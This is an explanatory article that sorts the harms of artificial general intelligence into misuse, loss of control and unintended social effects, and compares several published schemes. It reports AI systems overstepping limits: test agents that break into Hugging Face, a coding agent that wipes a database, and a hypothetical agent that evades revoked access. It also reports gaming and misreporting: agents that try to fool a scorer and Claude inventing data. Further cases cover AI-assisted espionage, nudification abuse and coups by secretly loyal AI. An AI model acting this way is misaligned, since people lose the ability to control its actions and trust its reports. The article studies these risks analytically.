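# Misuse, loss of control and unintended social effects: sorting the harms of artificial general intelligence

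## The three categories and where they come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. People who study its risks often sort the possible harms into three groups: harm that someone causes on purpose with an AI system, harm from a system that acts outside human control, and harm from well-meant systems that change how people think and behave. Governments, companies and researchers use several versions of this taxonomy, which differ in what they call the categories and sometimes in which harms they put in each.

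Definitions of AGI vary too. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, collects several in its briefing *AGI*. In 1997, a writer on international security used the term for systems usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and other definitions set a financial mark, such as $100 billion in profits. METR defines it as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. The choice of definition matters less for sorting harms than one might expect, because most of the taxonomies in use cover general-purpose AI (systems that can do many different tasks). METR applies their categories to AGI and notes that weaker systems could produce the same harms to a lesser degree.

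Misuse is harm that a person or group deliberately causes with an AI system. Suppose a fraudster uses a model to clone a young woman's voice from her holiday videos, then phones her grandfather in that voice and asks for bail money. This is misuse because the fraudster intended the harm and the model did what the fraudster asked.

Loss of control means that an AI system does things that the people responsible for it did not authorise, and that they cannot readily stop or correct it. Suppose a company has old servers cleared out by an AI agent, a system that takes actions on a computer without a person approving each one. The agent issues itself new login credentials, and when the engineers revoke its access, it keeps working from a machine they had forgotten about.

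That definition is fairly broad. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of research guided by more than 100 experts, reserve "loss of control" for cases where systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. On their definition, the server-cleaning agent stops counting as soon as an engineer finds a way to shut it down. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the existing definitions and found no consensus that policymakers could use.

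An unintended social effect is harm that arises when many people use or adapt to a system that works roughly as designed and that nobody meant to be harmful. Suppose a country gives every pupil a patient, accurate AI tutor, and ten years later employers notice that school-leavers cannot work through an unfamiliar problem alone.

### From two categories to three

The three-part division has no agreed founding text. It grew out of an older split between accidents and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out a research agenda on accidents in machine-learning systems. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) called the split between accidents and misuse "a prevailing approach in the field". Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when their motives are malicious. They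 describe accident risk as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. They proposed adding a structural perspective, arguing that a technology can also do harm by changing the incentives people face.

Accidents in the 2019 sense are a much broader category than loss of control, covering both a car that misjudges a situation and an agent that will not stop. Since 2019, loss of control has replaced accidents as one of the three categories, leaving it unclear where ordinary errors belong.

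The British government did much to spread the newer vocabulary when it hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published that September, has only two categories, misuse and loss of control. The document also uses the older pair, defining AI safety as preventing harms that "could be deliberate or accidental". It treats misinformation, bias and mass automation as wider societal risks, which the government thought other international processes and each country's own policy could handle better. The two categories were therefore a choice about what around 100 people would discuss in two days, not a claim that no other kinds of harm exist.

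A month later, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, which does have three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Societal harms include a degraded information environment, disruption of the labour market, and bias. Misuse includes biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns. The paper describes two routes to loss of control. People might hand over more and more decisions and find it hard to take them back, or AI systems might actively seek influence. Before these three categories, the paper lists "cross-cutting" risk factors, including weak commercial incentives for safety and the lack of technical standards. According to the chair's statement from the UK government, participants at the summit singled out misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing, and also discussed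 wider social impacts.

The governments at Bletchley also initiated the International AI Safety Report, whose first two editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Its three categories are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Report, had reviewed the British discussion paper, as had two of the Report's senior advisers, Arvind Narayanan and John McDermid. This overlap makes some continuity likely, but it does not show that one scheme was copied from the other. The malfunction category is a change, because it puts loss of control alongside what Bengio and colleagues call reliability challenges (fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice).

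The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. The 2026 edition leaves these to other bodies and keeps only labour markets and human autonomy under systemic risks. The contents of the social category therefore depend heavily on what the writers had agreed to cover, which matters when comparing the category across documents.

### How the schemes line up

Three more schemes use similar categories. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, divides risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. The chapter also describes "risk amplifiers", such as competitive races and accidents, which make every other risk more likely and more severe.

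The remaining two have four categories each, as Chin notes in a survey of rival schemes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, though its technical programme covers only the first two. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs.

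| What goes wrong | UK government, 2023 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Grey and Segerie, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses AI to do harm | Misuse | Malicious use, also "misuse" | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use |
| A system pursues the wrong aims or escapes control | Loss of control | Malfunctions (loss of control) | Misalignment | Misalignment | Rogue AIs |
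| A system or its operators make an error | Societal harms, in part | Malfunctions (reliability) | No category; accidents are an amplifier | Mistakes | Organisational risks |
| Wide use changes society | Societal harms | Systemic risks | Systemic risks | Structural risks | AI race, in part |
| Rivals cut corners on safety | No category; a cross-cutting factor | No category; discussed under risk management | No category; races are an amplifier | Structural risks | AI race |

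Only the top row matches closely. Even there, "malicious use" sounds narrower than "misuse", since a person can use a system recklessly or unethically without malice.

In the row on wrong aims and lost control, misalignment is a possible cause and loss of control a possible outcome, and either can occur without the other. Bengio and colleagues mention an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack him. They count it as misaligned because nobody intended such output, but its developer could still change it or switch it off. Conversely, the UK government points out that a bad actor could give a system an objective, such as self-preservation, that leads it to reduce human control. That system would be doing what its user wanted.

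The row for plain errors is the least consistent. Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which is known as hallucination. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a malfunction. The UK government discusses it under societal harms, along with the danger that a model recommends a toxic substance as medicine, though harm to one person from one bad answer fits poorly under that heading. Bias is also hard to classify. In the same paper, the government lists it under societal harms but adds that discrimination by a biased model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem".

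Only Hendrycks and colleagues give competition between developers its own category. In other classifications, it is mostly a background condition. The difference is partly a disagreement about what a category is for, since a race between companies does harm only when it leads to a misused, faulty or badly deployed system.

The social row overlaps with loss of control. The UK government counts it as loss of control when people come to depend on AI for decisions and gradually lose the ability to take them back. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, but they leave it out of their loss-of-control section and cover part of it under human autonomy, which they class as a systemic risk.

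"Systemic risk" means different things in different documents. Bengio and colleagues use it for risk from widespread deployment across society and the economy. In the EU AI Act, it is a legal term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice for such models lists four systemic risks, which Chin gives as cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Bengio and colleagues put loss of control under malfunctions and the other three under malicious use, so none of the four falls in their systemic category.

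### What makes a taxonomy good

People judge a scheme like this by four requirements. It should be exhaustive, so that every case fits some category, and mutually exclusive, so that no case fits more than one. Different people should apply it in the same way, and it should help someone choose a remedy.

The division into misuse, loss of control and unintended social effects clearly does not cover every harm. A chatbot that gives one patient the wrong dose of a drug fits none of the three categories, because nobody intended harm, the system has not escaped anyone's control, and a single error is not a social effect. The case would fit under "malfunctions" in the International AI Safety Report or "mistakes" in DeepMind's scheme. "Loss of control" could be widened to include every unwanted output, but the term would then be of little use because it would cover both a typing error and an uncontrollable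 system.

The categories can overlap. When a bad actor orders a system to preserve itself, for example, the case is both misuse and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues write that their categories "are not exhaustive or mutually exclusive" but offer a structured way to analyse different mechanisms of harm. METR gives nearly the same warning about its AGI scenarios, and Grey and Segerie expect most real risks to combine several causes. Overlap is harmless in a book, where a writer can discuss cyberattacks in two chapters. It causes more trouble when someone counts incidents by type, because counting an incident twice distorts the totals, or when a rule imposes a duty for one category but not for another that overlaps with it.

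Different people would probably not sort the same cases alike. Chin compared more than a dozen schemes and found that the choice and grouping of risks "seem to be fairly subjective". In *TASRA* (2023), for instance, Critch and Russell sort risks by accountability into six types. A Chinese framework in Chin's survey separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its application, without considering intent. People need firm definitions before they can agree on how to sort cases, and the *Playbook* review found that loss of control lacks one.

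The schemes are more helpful for choosing remedies. Grey and Segerie sort by cause because a cause suggests where to intervene. Chin matches measures to intent. For deliberate harm, the measures are checks on who the customers are, detection of malicious use and stronger security. For unintended harm, they are clearer accountability and analysis of why incidents happened. This matching makes some sense, since identity checks might have caught the voice-cloning fraudster but would do nothing about the AI tutors, whose customers are the schools they claim to be.

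The requirements also conflict. Adding a category named "other" makes any scheme exhaustive but doesn't help anyone choose a remedy. Counting every deliberate harm as misuse removes the overlap with loss of control, but it also draws attention away from the safeguards that should have stopped the system.

Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a single category. One dimension is intent. Another is competence, meaning whether the model succeeded at something people did not want or failed at something they did. Others record whether the source is a human, an AI or both, and whether one agent or several took part. Chin classifies a biological attack with AI help as intentional, competent and human, with a single agent. This approach handles mixed cases better than a list of categories does, but it no longer gives the short answer that ministers, courts and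 safety teams usually want about what kind of harm something was.

### Intent, control, and technology or society

Behind the three categories lie three tests, each of which takes the form of a question about an event.

The intent test sorts harms by whether somebody meant them. The UK government uses it to split false information between two headings, so an identical story can fall under either. Disinformation, which people spread to deceive, belongs to misuse, while falsehoods that people or models pass on without harmful intent belong to societal harms.

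The control test is whether a system was acting within what the people responsible for it had authorised, and whether they could have stopped or corrected it. Intent does not determine the answer, because a system can do terrible things while its owner remains fully in command, as the fraudster was.

The last test is whether the harm came from the technology or from society's response to it. When a model recommends a poison, the harm comes from its output. The UK government reports a different kind of concern from news outlets, that the public will increasingly distrust real photographs and videos because AI could have made them. In that case no model produced the images, and the harm comes from how people have adjusted to living with image generators.

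Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers, but the scheme has only three names, so the order of the questions matters. If intent comes first, every intended harm is misuse, whatever the other two answers are, which covers four of the eight combinations. Unintended harms in which the system was out of control count as loss of control, which covers two more. If the system was under control and the harm came from society's response, it is an unintended social effect. The scheme has no name for the last combination, an unintended harm from the output of a system under control, as in the case of the patient with the wrong dose.

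If we check for loss of control first, the case where a user ordered a system to preserve itself and its developer can no longer shut it down moves from misuse to loss of control, although the event is the same.

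## Intentional misuse: whose intention counts, and what must be intended

To apply the intent test, we have to decide whose intention counts, whether that person must intend the harm or only the act, and how to classify plans that fail.

### What the intent test leaves open

The developer who trains an AI model, the deployer who builds it into a product and the user who gives it instructions can each have intentions about how it is used. In the voice-cloning fraud, only the user meant any harm. If a company built a cloning app to sell to fraud gangs, the deployer would mean harm too. A developer who hid a function in a model for his own later use might be the only one with a bad purpose. Misuse includes harm intended by any of them, but the usual remedies don't address every case. Identity checks on customers, for example, help only when the wrongdoer is a customer.

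It is harder to say what the person must intend. Suppose a man uses an image generator to make a fake nude of a colleague from her photograph, then sends it to friends as a joke. He meant to make the picture but may never have thought about how it would affect her. If misuse requires a wish to harm, his conduct doesn't count, which few people would accept. But if a deliberate act is enough, the category is far too broad, because the government that gave every pupil an AI tutor also acted deliberately.

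A workable rule is that the person must intend the act and know the facts that make it wrong. The man knows that his colleague is real and has not agreed, while the government knows of no comparable fact about its tutors. The rule also covers spies, who want information and may not care whether anyone suffers.

An extremist who asks a model for help with a weapon and gets useless instructions intends harm but causes none. Someone estimating future risk should count the attempt, because the next one may work, but someone adding up damage should leave it out. It helps to call such cases attempted misuse and count them separately.

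### Between purpose and accident

Lawyers distinguish more states of mind than just "intended" and "unintended". A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, lists five legal levels of responsibility for an outcome. The table applies them to a company that sells a voice-cloning tool.

| Level | State of mind | The voice-cloning company |
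|---|---|---|
| Intent, or purpose | Wanted the outcome | Builds the tool to defraud pensioners |
| Oblique intent | Did not want the outcome but knew it would follow | Builds the tool for comedians, knowing that fraudsters will use it too |
| Recklessness | Knew the outcome might follow | Launches after its engineers warn that fraud is likely |
| Negligence | Should have known that the outcome might follow | Never asks how a criminal might use the tool |
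| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | Checks carefully, but a fraudster finds a route that no competent team would have foreseen |

This ladder is simplified, and legal systems draw the lines in different places. It still shows that a yes-or-no question about intent loses important distinctions. Someone who equates intending with wanting will count only purpose as intent, while someone who includes known side effects will also count oblique intent. Both will put recklessness and negligence in the same category as blameless accidents.

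In the three-part division, we can't even file these cases under accidents, because loss of control has replaced that category. The company that launched despite its engineers' warning did not want the fraud, so its own conduct is not misuse. The tool did what users told it to do, so nobody lost control. The harm came from the tool's output, so it is not an unintended social effect either. We would still file the fraud under misuse because of the fraudster, but we would not record the company's part in it. Critch and Russell do have a type for some conduct of this sort, which they call wilful indifference.

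The levels also require different evidence. To show purpose, oblique intent or recklessness, an investigator must establish what somebody wanted or knew, perhaps from emails. Negligence depends on what a competent person would have known, so a missing safety test may be enough to show it.

A fatal crash in 2018 shows how easily people disagree about harms that fall between intent and accident. According to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, engineers at Uber disabled an emergency brake on a self-driving car because they worried that it would make the car too cautious and look worse than competitors' vehicles. The post said the crash had structural causes but could also be described as an accident, given some incompetence by the engineers. A reader objected that the engineers almost certainly realized the car would be less safe, which would make them reckless.

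The post's author largely agreed, replying that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often from a complicated mixture of all three. The mixture is easier to analyse if we place each person on the ladder separately. An engineer might be reckless and a manager negligent in the same crash, and a single label for the crash wouldn't cover both.

### The quarrel over the word "accident"

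AI researcher David Krueger (2023, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*) thinks that most existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, comes from recklessness and negligence. He expects people to deploy AI without accounting for the harm to others, because he considers this the default for any such technology without regulation.

Krueger argued that calling the result an accident absolves people who "should have known better", and that calling it misuse suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are just selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He later added that he objected mainly to using the two words as a dichotomy, rather than to either word.

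Several readers thought Krueger had misjudged what "accident" means. John Wentworth said he associates the word with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while still blaming Boeing. Shah thought that "structural", the term Krueger favours, excuses people more, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes pointed to the official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which assigned plenty of blame.

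These examples show that people can be to blame for an accident, though some people may not hear the word that way. Another reader reported that road-safety specialists are abandoning it because it sounds like an excuse. Krueger conceded that Shah had a good point about rhetoric, but still worried that "accident" leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when they have incentives to be less careful.

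Seb Farquhar noticed that Wentworth and Krueger barely disagreed about the facts. Both accept that a disaster can be unintended and also negligent. Krueger's point that such a disaster falls between accident and misuse holds however we define "accident". If those are the only two categories, we can't record that the developer was careless.

Byrnes also defended distinguishing cases where the people who switched on an AGI wanted it to kill everyone from cases where it did so and they did not want that. He finds that newcomers assume he means the first even after he has told them 25 times that he means the second. Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident. That is a fair point about the word "accident", but it gives no reason to stop distinguishing the two cases.

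However, Byrnes mostly wants to preserve a distinction about whether the system did what its makers intended. This is closer to the control test than to a judgement of anyone's conduct. He also gave an example that fits neither accident nor misuse. Two countries at war each order an AGI to win, both systems obey, and the crossfire wipes out humanity. Nobody lost control of a system, and Byrnes would not call either side's conduct misuse. He eventually agreed that accident and misuse make a poor dichotomy for AGI.

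Rob Bensinger described a person who tries to use an AGI to become dictator but fails to align it with their aims. Bensinger would classify this as an accident. If you are "completely unable to achieve that goal", he argued, what you wanted from the AI makes no difference, and events will unfold much as they would in any other accident.

Bensinger's argument is right for an engineer, since the technical failure is the same whoever uses the system. But it omits facts that matter to anyone trying to prevent the disaster. The would-be dictator needed access to the system and perhaps the silence of colleagues, so people could have stopped him before the alignment failure mattered. The argument also depends on his failing completely, and a dictator who rules for ten years before losing control of the system gets what he wanted for a while. It is better to record the case as an attempted misuse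 followed by a loss of control.

Bensinger also had a good reply to a proposal to replace "accident" with "recklessness". He said that researchers would not feel reckless and would therefore conclude that the risk was low. He preferred that they look at the properties of the AI. The ladder is a way of judging what people did about a danger, but a poor way of finding the danger.

### GTG-1002: an attack that AI mostly carried out

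In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

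People chose the targets and built the framework that gave Claude its tasks. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. The operators decided whether to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen logins to go further, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six such critical decisions per campaign. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

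These figures are estimates from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used, and outsiders cannot easily check them. Anthropic's full report applies the 80 to 90% figure to tactical work, while its shorter summary applies it to the whole campaign. The company also had to correct the summary from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Even if the upper figure for Claude's share of the work is right, this is misuse, because the operators made the decisions. They wanted the data, picked the victims and approved the break-ins, which puts them at the top of the ladder. They also lied to Claude, saying that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm, and split the operation into tasks that looked innocent one at a time. Even someone who credits a model with intentions would therefore have to place Claude somewhere near a locksmith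 hired by a burglar who lied about the job.

The answer is less clear for the control test, because Claude was doing exactly what its operators wanted but Anthropic forbids. Whose authority counts therefore matters for control as well as for intent. It doesn't change the result here, since the operators could have stopped at any point and Anthropic did cut them off, banning accounts over ten days as it identified them.

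Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including logins that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. Bengio and colleagues would call these errors malfunctions if they occurred on their own, but here they hindered the misuse.

Anthropic's own place on the ladder is harder to settle. It knew that criminals might use Claude for hacking, because it had found an earlier case that summer, in which people directed the work much more closely. But recklessness must mean more than going ahead despite a known chance of harm, or nearly every company that sells a capable model would be reckless. It also depends on whether the risk was reasonable and what the company did to reduce it, which the simplified ladder leaves out. Anthropic says that it trains Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour, and that the abilities the attackers exploited are also crucial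 for cyber defence.

The standard of reasonable care will also change as companies learn more. By September 2026, Anthropic had published a further misuse report that covered dozens of labelled threat groups.

### Grok: users' requests and a developer's choices

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI brought an image generator to the social network X as part of its chatbot, Grok. Users gave Grok photographs of real people, including children, and asked it to undress them. According to Computer Weekly, the research group AI Forensics analysed 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people presented as women. We can't determine from these figures how many of the people had agreed.

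Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It is less certain how many would meet a legal definition. In January, Hindustan Times reported in *Global regulators crack down on explicit content on Elon Musk's Grok* that Australia's regulator said the child-related examples it had reviewed so far did not meet the threshold in Australian law.

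The users clearly fall under intentional misuse, because they meant to make the images, and anyone who uploaded a stranger's photograph knew that the person had not agreed. Musk placed the responsibility on them, saying that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded such content. On that account, Grok is no different from the voice-cloning tool in the grandfather's case.

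*Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) describes suits that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon filed on 23 November 2026. Virginia alleges that the company, now part of SpaceX, removed industry-standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, to win users for a lagging product. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". The company answered that such material is abhorrent and that the individuals who try to create it should be prosecuted.

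Vergnolle also thinks the company removed the safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She found that X's annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act never mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

No court has found any of this to be true. If Virginia proves everything it alleges, it will have shown that xAI deliberately weakened its safeguards and wanted Grok to produce nudity, but not that xAI wanted pictures of people who had not consented. Those pictures would be a known side effect if the company's managers were sure they would follow, the result of recklessness if the managers thought them likely, and the result of negligence if nobody asked whether they would follow.

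The company's culpability also changed over time, although its users went on doing the same thing. After Reuters reported the flood of images on 3 January, xAI could not claim ignorance. It limited the image tools on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January, X announced a block on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, but the block applied only in places where such images are illegal, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools*. An investigation found explicit images still on the platform in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* noted in October that Reuters had also found Grok still sexualising pictures of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.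 A company that might have been negligent in December is at least reckless if it knows about such results and does not fix the fault.

Regulators have mostly avoided asking what xAI intended. Ofcom (2026), which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that one question was whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service. In an October update, Ofcom said it had also examined how easily users could report illegal content and how X decided what to do about their reports. These questions concern whether X took enough care, and Ofcom can answer them without proving that anyone at X wanted the images made.

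At that point, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not issued even a provisional view on whether X broke the law. The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. For now, we can classify the users' conduct with some confidence, but the developer's only as somewhere between negligence and oblique intent. The term "misuse" accurately describes the users' part in the Grok case, but it doesn't cover the developer's.

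### When the owner of an AGI seizes power

GTG-1002 broke Anthropic's rules. The owner of an AGI writes the rules, so we cannot recognise misuse by looking for a breach of them.

Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes several ways in which advanced AI could remove that need. Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that pass security tests and are then used by the armed forces. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest AI capabilities in weapons development, strategy and persuasion to themselves until they were powerful enough to seize control.

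In all of these cases, somebody wants the outcome, so the intent test is easy to apply. It is harder to say why the conduct is *mis*use, because the owner may have legal title to the system and every right to give it orders. The standard has to come from outside the company, from a constitution or from the rights of the people who would lose their say. Even the law may not settle the matter, because a leader who controls the legislature can change it first. Calling a seizure of power misuse is therefore a political judgement about legitimate authority, and nobody can make it just by examining a record of what the system did.

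The control test gives different results depending on whose control we consider. Suppose a defence ministry buys drones that were secretly designed to obey the founder of the company that made them. If the drones turn on the government, the ministry has lost control of them but the founder has not. If we ask about intent first, we classify the case as misuse, which seems right because the founder is the person to stop. But the ministry's best protection is to inspect the drones for hidden aims before accepting them, and it would need the same inspection if the aims had arisen by mistake in training.

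A comment in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup has to trust the AI to seize power and cannot easily use people to keep it in check, which would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. No such coup has been attempted, so the argument is untested. If it is correct, a coup is fairly likely to end as in Bensinger's example, with the dictator losing control of his AGI, and nobody could tell whether to classify the event as misuse or loss of control until it was over.

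Some writers avoid these difficulties by defining misuse much more widely. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, uses the word for existential risks that arise from human decisions instead of from autonomous AI. The definition covers dictatorship, wars that start through miscalculation, and a slow "decay" in which automation brings inequality and unrest. It therefore includes harm from reckless and negligent conduct. But it also includes many of the harms that the three-part division calls unintended social effects, so to call a harm misuse is to say little more than that people were responsible for it.

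One of Martin's scenarios shows why a wider definition is still tempting. A government sets up mass surveillance because it needs to stop people from building weapons with AI. After the danger passes, the surveillance stays and officials keep finding new uses for it. Nobody planned a dictatorship, though many of the officials could have foreseen one. On the narrower definition, the scenario becomes misuse only when someone decides to use the system to stay in power, and by then nobody may be able to object.

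## Loss of control: when a system acts outside its authority

An AI system can act outside its authority briefly or permanently, and cause anything from no damage to a great deal. Definitions of loss of control differ in which of these cases they cover. They draw on four conditions: the system does something people didn't authorise, people struggle to stop it, the harm is severe, and the situation is permanent.

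### What the definitions require

The broad definition, which covered the server-cleaning agent, applies even if people eventually regain control and nobody is harmed. Bengio and colleagues use a much narrower definition. Their 2025 edition referred to "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a slow and costly recovery would count. The 2026 wording, "extremely costly or impossible", includes such a recovery if the cost is extreme. They set no minimum level of harm, but they focus on particularly severe scenarios, which they distinguish from the unwanted behaviour of current systems.

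They also say that loss of control would require three conditions together. The system needs the capability to undermine control, for example by hiding what it does or carrying out long plans, and a propensity to use that capability harmfully. People also have to deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach and what it is permitted to do.

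In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, divide loss of control into degrees. They found no agreed definition, so they reviewed 130 works to see how writers imagine it happening. They identified 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They compared these by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people suffer and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by preventing the system from doing more and by halting whatever it has already set off.

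The result is three degrees:

- **Deviation** is a departure from human intent that does limited harm and is relatively easy to contain. One example is a coding agent that wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as harm can be and permanent, as in human extinction. The other four scenarios belong here.

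Deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. Stix and colleagues don't count deviation as loss of control, because none of the 12 scenarios involved less damage than that, though they think some deviations may be early warnings. The lack of smaller scenarios is weak evidence about what the term means, because people who write scenarios about AI naturally choose disasters over minor incidents.

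The figure comes from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation. But the assessment used a lower threshold of $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so if an AI system did $500 million of damage to a power grid, the department would count it as a national-level event while the *Playbook* would classify it as only a deviation.

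The scenarios rarely included enough detail about persistence to measure it, so Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both scales. In practice, the scheme therefore sorts events by economic damage. It can't identify, among the 12 cases, a system that did enormous harm but was easy to switch off, or one that did little harm but that nobody could stop.

| Definition | Departure from what people authorised | Difficulty of stopping it | Severity | Permanence |
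|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad definition | Required | People cannot readily stop or correct it | No minimum | Not required |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Usual, but someone could order a system to undermine control | Extremely costly or impossible | No minimum, though the focus is on severe cases | Not required |
| Deviation | Required | Relatively easy | Below about $1.4 billion | Not permanent |
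| Bounded loss of control | Required | Difficult but possible | Above about $1.4 billion | Not permanent |
| Strict loss of control | Required | Impossible | Maximal, such as extinction | Permanent |

### Leaving bounds and handing over control

People can also lose control of a system that never acts outside its authority. Suppose a port uses an AI system to propose the order in which ships unload. At first the harbour master checks every proposal, then only the unusual ones, then none. Ten years later, the system has only ever done what the port asked, but nobody there can plan a day's unloading without it, and switching it off would be extremely costly.

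At the port, people stopped making decisions that were theirs to make, whereas the server-cleaning agent made one that nobody had authorized it to make. This difference matters for prevention. An agent that exceeds its permissions does so at a particular moment, and a monitor could detect that action, but the port's system does nothing that a monitor would report. The slow handover of decisions therefore needs separate treatment, and the rest of this discussion covers systems that exceed their permissions.

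Some people might also remove a system's restrictions deliberately. Bengio and colleagues mention malice, a belief that less human control would be good, and emotional attachment to AI systems as possible motives. If we ask about intent first, the malicious cases are misuse. A person who frees a chatbot out of sympathy is harder to classify, because he intends to free it but may expect no harm.

### The attack on Hugging Face

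In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. The fullest accounts are a technical report from OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August.

OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. Each agent was instructed to use one particular flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

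About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest of the agents ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the one OpenAI sells to the public.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 that no model had ever solved. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up when agents began to communicate.

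The agents began on 8 July by leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. METR found that by 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

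Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% took part. That proportion is alarming, but it covers only agents that had already found the board, usually after getting stuck on an impossible task. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total.

#### Why the agents did it

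OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. But METR studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check the record of their actions and reject answers obtained by cheating. They therefore looked for ways to fool it, and hoped that data on Hugging Face would contain clues. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting their answers without carrying out the attack.

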